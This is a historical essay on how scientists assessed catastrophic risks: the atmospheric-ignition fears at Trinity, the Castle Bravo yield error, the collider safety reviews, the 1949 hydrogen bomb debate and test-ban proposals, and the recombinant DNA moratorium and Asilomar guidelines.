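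The experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the young physicists who took the measurements what they were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, as Wiescher and Langanke report, so the real margin was wider than the calculated one. By then the United States had exploded atomic bombs in the air and under water. In 1979 physicists at the Livermore laboratory worked out what it would take to set fire to the oceans, and arrived at a bomb of 20 million megatons and a sea with twenty times its actual amount of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. (A megaton is a million tons of TNT, and the largest bomb ever exploded gave about 50 of them.)

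### Three in a million

Many accounts of this episode cite a probability from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Calculations then put the chance slightly lower, and the project continued.

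There are good reasons to doubt this. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Salisbury CND (2025), a British anti-nuclear group, quotes Ord's book *The Precipice*, which gives a different standard, in which Compton wanted a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, and named no figure. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

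The 1946 calculation could not have produced a probability of ignition. A safety factor of 60 means that cooling is 60 times as great as heating. Converting that ratio into a probability would require guessing how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's number in 1975, Bethe replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right that the nitrogen in air can't burn in this way. But the people who decided to go ahead in 1945 had only an argument that it can't, and the argument used reaction rates that nobody had measured. Bethe was a little more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Enrico Fermi took joking bets at Trinity on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one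 of the project's senior administrators, was startled by how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to count this kind of doubt. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

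A safety report normally gives only one of these numbers, P(X|A), which is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. To calculate the overall risk, we also need the probability that the argument has a serious flaw and the probability of the catastrophe if it does.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, we put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is right and catastrophe still happens is about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is wrong and catastrophe happens is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had put the risk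 at zero, the whole risk would come from that possibility.

Doubt about the argument behind a reported risk of one in a billion should usually raise the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher. For a moderate risk, such doubt is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the number people know least about. If we put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. We can't get the right value from the formula, but it shows readers of a safety report which two numbers are missing. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10 per cent raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

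Ord and colleagues have some evidence on how often arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all got the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. These figures come largely from medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may do better. Most of the errors were also small, and a rounding mistake in the ignition calculation would not have mattered much with a safety factor of 60.

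### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out ignition, later made a larger mistake. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at the laboratory expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would add to the explosion but assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, so they left it out of their model. According to Ord, lithium-7 contributed more of the energy than lithium-6 did. He takes 5 megatons as the prediction, which makes the actual yield three times the predicted one. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, which relies partly on newspaper reports of the time, reports that a test in November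 1952 had also released more than five times the predicted energy. If that is right, Bravo was the second test in sixteen months to far exceed its predicted yield.

Ord argues that we should want less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in a calculation on which everybody's life depends. He doubts that the wartime physicists met that standard, since the Bravo team had more time and knew more about fusion and still got the yield badly wrong. One or two bad tests aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and predicting a yield is harder than showing that it stays below some very high limit. A threefold error would not have used up a 60-fold safety margin. The type of mistake is more worrying, because the Bravo designers left out a reaction, and a safety margin doesn't protect against a process that isn't in the model.

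Wiescher and Langanke point out that the ignition report left out the effect of the bomb's neutrons on nitrogen. The neutrons turned some of it into radioactive carbon without igniting the air, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of that carbon in the atmosphere.

### The collider reviews

Physicists later faced a similar question about particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and this time they could discuss it in public. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They also feared "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, and a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread through space at the speed of light.

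Unlike Teller's colleagues, the collider reviewers had a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, many with far more energy than a collider can reach, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and the Moon has survived. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require a correct theory of black holes or strange matter.

The cosmic-ray argument needed repairs, as Ord and colleagues explain. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon flies off fast and may do no harm, but two beams that collide head-on can produce something slow. One group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strange matter these collisions made would slow down and end up inside new stars, and if it were dangerous, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC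 ran. But their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can live only on planets that have survived, so they would find their own planet intact even in a universe where planets often blow up. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and got a more reassuring result than before, with a risk below one in a trillion per year.

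In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a safety argument for the LHC that could still hold if one of its parts were wrong. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, physics suggests that they should also keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have lodged inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If they do neither, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that we still see. Their paper gives no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Such a small number is reliable only if the physics behind it is right, and nobody can be that sure of a long calculation.

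Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it settled the question. If we would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of disaster in that event must be under 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without an argument. That seems a bit harsh, because even if the safety case were flawed, a black hole disaster would still require nature to have several odd features that nobody has seen. But this is an argument about P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety case is wrong, and they wanted somebody to write down and defend such an argument.

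### Better checking, and how much is enough

Ord thinks Los Alamos could have done more even under wartime secrecy. It could have set up a red team to make the strongest possible case against the test, including the argument that even a small remaining risk was too much. It could also have asked a separate team to start from scratch, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. Ord and colleagues describe a version in which a "blue" team makes an impartial estimate, a red team attacks it, and both revise their work over several rounds.

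If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Two teams at Los Alamos would not have been independent, because they would have shared the same training, the same wish for the bomb to work and the same lack of data on nitrogen. A second team might well have caught a slip in the algebra, but the project needed a measurement to find out how readily nitrogen fuses.

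Outside review worked reasonably well for the colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom found their gap in a published argument, and another physicist, Adrian Kent, noticed that the RHIC analysis misstated its own probabilities in different versions. Outsiders could do much less to check the work on the bomb because it was secret. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe to object to an underwater test. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was very weak.

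The usual objection to such demands is that they could block any new experiment, because nobody can prove that anything is perfectly safe, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dropping a pencil could end the world, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is close to Hansson's test of alternative effects. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is about AI, calls the objection "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities count, anyone can forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that we should look at who is raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are not tiny.

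Pencils are an easier case than bombs or colliders, though, because Teller and the colliders' critics had each proposed a mechanism for disaster. Ord and colleagues would accept an experiment once the remaining risk is small compared with the stakes, but if the stakes include all future generations, some people will never find it small enough. It may be more useful to ask how much would be lost by waiting for another check and whether the check could change anyone's mind. A few more months of review add little to the many years it takes to build a collider. Delaying Trinity in the middle of a war would have been much harder to justify, but three years before the test, Oppenheimer and Compton had already agreed that they needed experiments. It isn't clear whether the accelerators of the time were capable of them.

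## The hydrogen bomb and the first plans for international control, 1944 to 1952

In 1944, while Los Alamos was still building the first atomic bomb, Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about it. He expected Soviet physicists to make their own bomb eventually, and thought Stalin would be more likely to accept controls if he heard of the weapon from his allies before they used it. Churchill met Bohr in May and rejected the idea. In September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr watched in case he talked to the Russians. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant also urged an approach to the Soviets, without success. They argued in part that a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which did not yet exist, might follow the atomic one, and hoped this prospect would make the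 government consider international control.

The American government proposed international controls in 1946. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, led the planning, with Robert Oppenheimer as the most influential scientist. They started from the problem that a uranium mine or a reactor can supply either a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would always have to guess a government's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium and carry out every dangerous step, leaving only the safe work to nations. A government that ran its own separation plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

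Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States was to give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists scholars' explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Some also think the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. That suspicion had some basis, because Soviet physicists would have had to stop before learning to make a bomb, while the Americans would have kept their knowledge. But Stalin already wanted his own bomb and might have refused a fairer plan too.

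### A weapon without a design

Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi talked about a hydrogen bomb over lunch in early 1942. They wanted to use the heat of an atomic bomb to make deuterium nuclei fuse. Deuterium cost cents per gram, while the explosive in an atomic bomb cost hundreds of dollars per gram. Designers could keep adding deuterium, so the size of the explosion would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

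By early 1944 Los Alamos was having trouble with the hydrogen bomb. Deuterium needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees to fuse, and the hot fuel would lose its heat too quickly. Rapid heat loss also stops a bomb from setting fire to the air, but here the physicists wanted the fuel to heat faster than it cooled. Tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but reactors make it with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

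In October 1944 Teller still predicted that the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would be feasible soon after the first atomic bomb, and estimated that about 100 scientists and technicians could build it. In May 1945 Oppenheimer thought it would take at least three years. Then almost nobody worked on it. Galison and Bernstein quote Teller's later recollection that only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months. In August 1949 Teller put it last on a list of topics for a meeting on weapons.

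That same month the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and an American plane picked up the radioactive debris over the North Pacific. Los Alamos had assumed the first Soviet test wouldn't happen until 1952. John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, told his colleagues to stop assuming any timetable for the Soviets and to work as fast as their resources allowed.

The Soviet test made people in Washington care more about whether a hydrogen bomb would work, though it had no bearing on the answer. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and on 5 October one of its five members, Lewis Strauss, called for an effort on the hydrogen bomb as large as the wartime effort on the atomic bomb. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez went to Washington to press for the same thing.

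### The advice of October 1949

The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair, and none would endorse a high-priority programme.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) declined to give odds for any particular design of hydrogen bomb, but judged that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Its members thought that calculations could never settle whether the bomb was possible, and that only a full test would add much to their confidence. They warned that it might take many tests to find a design that worked, or to show that none did. Finding out whether the bomb was possible would therefore require most of the work of building it.

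Everyone on the committee hoped the world could avoid the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the country to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, that fallout from a few large bombs might affect the whole world, and that even demonstrating that the weapon worked would leave people worse off. They doubted that the Soviets would have one within ten years. If the Soviets built and used one, they argued, the United States could reply just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

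Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion that relied more on principle. They argued that no one could justify using such a weapon on any ethical view that gives a person "a certain individuality and dignity", even a person in an enemy country. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting work on it was wrong, and to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it. They thought that if a country broke the pledge and tested a weapon, other countries could probably detect the test without sending inspectors.

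Although Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil "in any light," only they made their refusal depend on the Soviet response. Galison and Bernstein point out that the two men, like the majority, thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, yet never explained why America would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets got one. The majority hoped that American restraint would set an example, but McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting the Soviets to follow it. The majority's written case didn't depend on that hope, though, because they also argued that America would be safe without the hydrogen bomb.

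Few of these people held the same view throughout. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported research on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed the majority opinion against developing it. He later said that Conant's firmness was one reason he changed his mind. The physics had not changed in those nine days, so his other reasons were presumably ethical and strategic.

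### The case for building it

Teller told Fermi in 1945 that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, and opponents could only delay it by some years. In October 1949 he wrote that Los Alamos must either develop it as soon as possible or be able to say with reasonable confidence that it wasn't feasible. This is a sensible way to treat a speculative danger, since proof that the bomb couldn't work would have been reassuring. But if the committee was right that only tests could settle the question, both options led to much the same programme.

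The two sides also disagreed about how useful the Super would be. In December, Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee and president of Caltech, compared it with atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. For any realistic target, though, DuBridge thought about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. Building one Super would therefore mean giving up eight atomic bombs to get the effect of thirty. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would cost a third to half as much per square mile destroyed.

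DuBridge thought this gain too small to justify a weapon useful only for annihilating large cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, could use the same numbers to support their view that the Super would use ore and factories more efficiently than atomic bombs. They estimated that developing one and finding out whether it worked would cost $100 million to $200 million, at most a tenth of what the wartime project had cost.

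Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument. He asked Truman how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that did the same. DuBridge answered that the United States didn't need to show that atomic bombs were moral, and that if its position was already bad, it could at least avoid making that position worse.

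The prospect of a Soviet weapon mattered more than any of this. The Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that American restraint would not stop anybody else. Strauss asked his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, three questions in writing. Smyth answered yes when asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. When asked whether America could then accept being without one, he wrote "I don't know" and asked whether America could accept the international situation that it had helped to create.

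In November, Smyth and two other commissioners opposed the bomb, and two supported it. Truman asked three officials to advise him: Acheson, by now secretary of state, Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence. After talking to Oppenheimer, Acheson wondered how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended that Truman go ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. By one account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

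The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have told the Soviets much of use about the hydrogen bomb, because the Americans did not know how to make one. But the case added to the alarm, and on 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone had shown that the weapon was possible.

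Truman had wanted to decide before any public debate and had barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the subject. The General Advisory Committee had asked him to declassify enough to explain the issue to the public. In a March 1950 poll, 68 per cent of Americans wanted the government to try for international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail. In 1954 the commission withdrew the security clearance of Oppenheimer, one of the advisers who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and his opposition was one of the charges against him.

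Bundy thinks that Truman made the right choice on the evidence he had, but that his advisers gave him too few options, only unilateral restraint or an all-out effort. Nobody showed him how the Fermi-Rabi pledge could have become a ban on testing, or even asked Fermi and Rabi to explain their idea further.

### A limit that needed no inspectors

By the middle of 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others had calculated that the much-debated hydrogen bomb design would be extremely hard to ignite. Ulam recalled that the news once brought Teller to tears. Hans Bethe, who had refused to work on the bomb, agreed to consult on it after the Korean War began, but he still hoped it would prove impossible.

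Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb would squeeze a separate container of fusion fuel before the fuel ignited. The dense fuel could then burn faster than it lost heat. Truman had ordered preparations for production about a year before anyone had this idea. The committee's forecast turned out well, since the first full test came three years after its report. It probably helped that the members gave odds for the whole effort rather than for the design they had at the time. Francis Perrin's estimate of tons of uranium, by contrast, was useful only for the kind of atomic bomb he had in mind.

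The United States planned the first full test, called Mike, for 1 November 1952. The device would weigh about 80 tons, far too heavy to use as a weapon, and officials expected it to take about another 18 months to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

That spring the State Department brought together a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members were Oppenheimer, Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, the college president John Dickey and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment, according to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). At a private session on 6 May they accepted Oppenheimer as chairman, decided to ask for Bundy as secretary and widened their own terms of reference, according to the department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952). The panel later suggested that the United States postpone Mike and seek an agreement with the Soviets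 that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb.

The proposal made use of the technical doubts the committee had expressed in 1949. If nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing one, a ban on tests would keep the weapon out of both arsenals. Other countries would detect a test that large, as the Americans had detected the much smaller Soviet explosion of 1949. The ban would therefore not need inspectors on Soviet soil, which Stalin would never have accepted, or an international authority to own uranium mines. It would also let physicists on both sides continue their calculations.

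Deciding exactly which tests to ban would still have been hard. The General Advisory Committee had strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel in its core. A ban on every explosion involving fusion would have stopped this work too, while a looser rule might have let each side move gradually towards a hydrogen bomb through smaller tests. A limit on the size of the explosion would probably have been easier to check, but the two governments never discussed one.

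A ban also had to come before the first test. Bush understood this and took his case to Acheson in early 1952. Bundy thinks Acheson was almost certainly right that the test had too much technical and political momentum to be stopped. Nobody asked Truman to delay it for the sake of a ban. When some people suggested waiting because the test would fall only days before a presidential election, he thought they were letting politics interfere with national security. State Department officials did not want to appear to be suppressing the panel's views. But in a memorandum printed alongside the department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), they wrote that they saw no "necessary connection" between the election and the panel's work.

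Thomas Murray, one of the atomic energy commissioners, wanted instead to test first and negotiate afterward. His draft *Memorandum for the National Security Council* (Murray, 1952) proposed that the United States announce a successful test and use the occasion to offer the Soviets new talks on control. After a success, the Americans would know how to build the weapon and the Soviets would not. A ban on testing would therefore have struck Moscow much as the Baruch Plan had, though Murray's approach may have looked like negotiating from strength.

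Mike went ahead on schedule and yielded about 10 megatons, roughly double the 5 or so that planners had expected. The Future of Life Institute incorrectly reports that the yield was more than five times the forecast. Dwight Eisenhower, who won the election three days after the test, learned of it from a top secret memorandum.

### Would restraint have worked?

Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch in October 1949 that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. The Soviet record suggests that they would have built it anyway. A group of Soviet physicists that included Andrei Sakharov started work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision, and Bundy found no sign that their government ever hesitated. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

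The majority's other claim, that the United States could safely hold back even if the Soviets did not, looks much stronger. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It yielded about 400 kilotons, less than an ordinary atomic bomb the Americans had tested nine months earlier. The Soviets did not test a bomb comparable in design to Mike until November 1955. If the United States had waited until August 1953 to start, and had then taken as long as it actually took to get from Truman's order to Mike, it would have tested such a bomb in about May 1956, six months after the Soviets, with a large stock of atomic bombs to protect it in the meantime.

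The physicist Herbert York makes this argument in more detail in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and thinks the real gap would have been smaller. Mike showed Soviet physicists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. York expects that without Mike they would have taken until well after 1955. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, also suggest that the test may have helped the Soviets more than any spy did. Soviet weapon scientists later denied that they had learned anything useful from the debris. Even if that is true, they almost certainly learned from the test that a very large hydrogen explosion was possible.

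Strauss believed that a late start on the hydrogen bomb would have left the country at the Soviets' mercy. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" on technical grounds, but adds that no president could have escaped severe political damage if the Soviets had seemed to get the hydrogen bomb first. So unilateral restraint probably would not have endangered the country, but it was a serious political risk for any president who chose it. A mutual ban would have carried less of that risk, because a president could have resumed testing as soon as the Soviets broke it.

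Nobody proposed such a ban to Stalin, so it is unknown whether he would have agreed. He died in March 1953, four months after Mike, so even a short delay would have left the decision to his successors. By then the Soviets were five months from their own first test, and they might have suspected that the Americans were proposing a ban to prevent it. In 1963, when all three already had hydrogen bombs, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did ban tests in the atmosphere. They relied on detection from outside to catch cheating, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

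## Recombinant DNA: a pause, a conference and a set of rules

Physicists failed to agree to withhold their fission papers in 1939, and nobody ever offered Stalin a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Molecular biologists had more success. In July 1974, eleven of them asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that no one had shown to be dangerous, and it seems that everyone did so for the next seven months.

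Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. If they put the joined DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it every time it divides. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign part is usually one gene or less. The bacterium has thousands of genes of its own, so the method does not produce an organism that is half one species and half another.

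The basic technique existed by the middle of 1973. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California had joined two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. They had then put the result into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Soon afterwards, as Cohen describes in *The Manipulation of Genes*, they and their colleagues inserted genes from a toad. But it was only a conjecture that altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread disease or cancer.

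### The experiment Berg put off

Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the virus's DNA inside *E. coli*. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that he would be putting a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone the step involving *E. coli* (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). His laboratory did make the joined molecule, but according to Harvard University's *SV40 Dimerization*, the molecule could not have copied itself inside the bacterium.

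Berg then organised a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence that known viruses cause human cancer and could not confirm a single case. SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, but the records of several million recipients showed no sign of extra cancers. The participants thought somebody should eventually do a fuller search.

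Boyer spoke about the new technique that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, and somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the possible dangers. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also agreed to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* in September. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

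By then other scientists were writing to Stanford for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" that some planned the same sort of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. As with the unilateralist's curse, one laboratory's restraint achieved little if another could still run the experiment.

### What the letter asked for

Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in July. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee wanted researchers to weigh carefully any work with ordinary animal DNA, such as Cohen and Boyer's toad genes,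 but did not ask them to halt it.

The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". This was close to a mere-possibility argument, but they did have a mechanism in mind, since *E. coli* lives in people and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. They were also asking only for a pause and some research, which take less evidence to justify than a ban.

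Ephraim Anderson, who studied outbreaks of gut infections in Britain, wished the Academy had presented its statement "less pompously". *Nature* had left a word out of its version, which made the statement seem to forbid work he had been doing for years. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

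### Sorting experiments by risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg had chosen whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

The conference nearly broke down over details. On the second day, a working group presented a long, strict classification of experiments with bacteria. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter the year before, but now called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

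That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria, and carriers for the foreign DNA, that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Until then people had mostly discussed physical containment, which means keeping bacteria inside a room or a cabinet. Several scientists who worked with bacterial viruses stayed up that night and had a design for a safer carrier on paper by morning.

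*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) combined the two kinds of containment in a four-level scale and listed a group of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Example | Laboratory | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
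| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Limited access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, cabinets for work that makes sprays | Ordinary strains until safer ones are ready |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure than outside | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Thoroughly tested strains that can grow only in the laboratory |
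| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous germs | No existing laboratory is adequate | No existing strain is adequate |

Biologists who thought the fears absurd and those who were worried could both accept this scale, because it let most experiments resume while the riskiest work waited. A scientist whose experiment fell into a stricter category could switch to a weaker strain, which could make the experiment safer "by many orders of magnitude" and so reduce the need for an expensive containment room. The participants agreed to share improved strains freely.

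Using both kinds of barrier also made sense mathematically. Suppose that one bacterium in a thousand escapes from the room and one in a million can survive outside. If the two are independent, one in a billion does both. Independence is more plausible here than it would have been for two teams checking the ignition calculation at Los Alamos, because a technician who carelessly leaves a cabinet open does not help a bacterium survive without a nutrient found only in the laboratory. But the weakened strains must be as weak as their makers think, and the organisers wanted rigorous tests before anyone relied on them.

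The weak point was the sorting of experiments by risk. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they described the categories as interim assignments that scientists would revise up or down. They treated DNA from warm-blooded animals as riskier than DNA from a frog because they guessed, reasonably but with no measurements to go on, that it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people.

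On the last evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for a sentence that began "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards". In the final vote, only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen.

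### From a statement to rules

The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director that year and later wrote the history, issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976, after a public meeting and several rounds of comments. They set out four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. They also set out three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile, and show the committee data on how well it survived. NIH also prohibited some experiments outright, as well as the deliberate release of altered organisms into the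 environment.

The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached the floor of either house. Companies could submit their plans voluntarily, and 51 had registered safety committees with the NIH by 1983.

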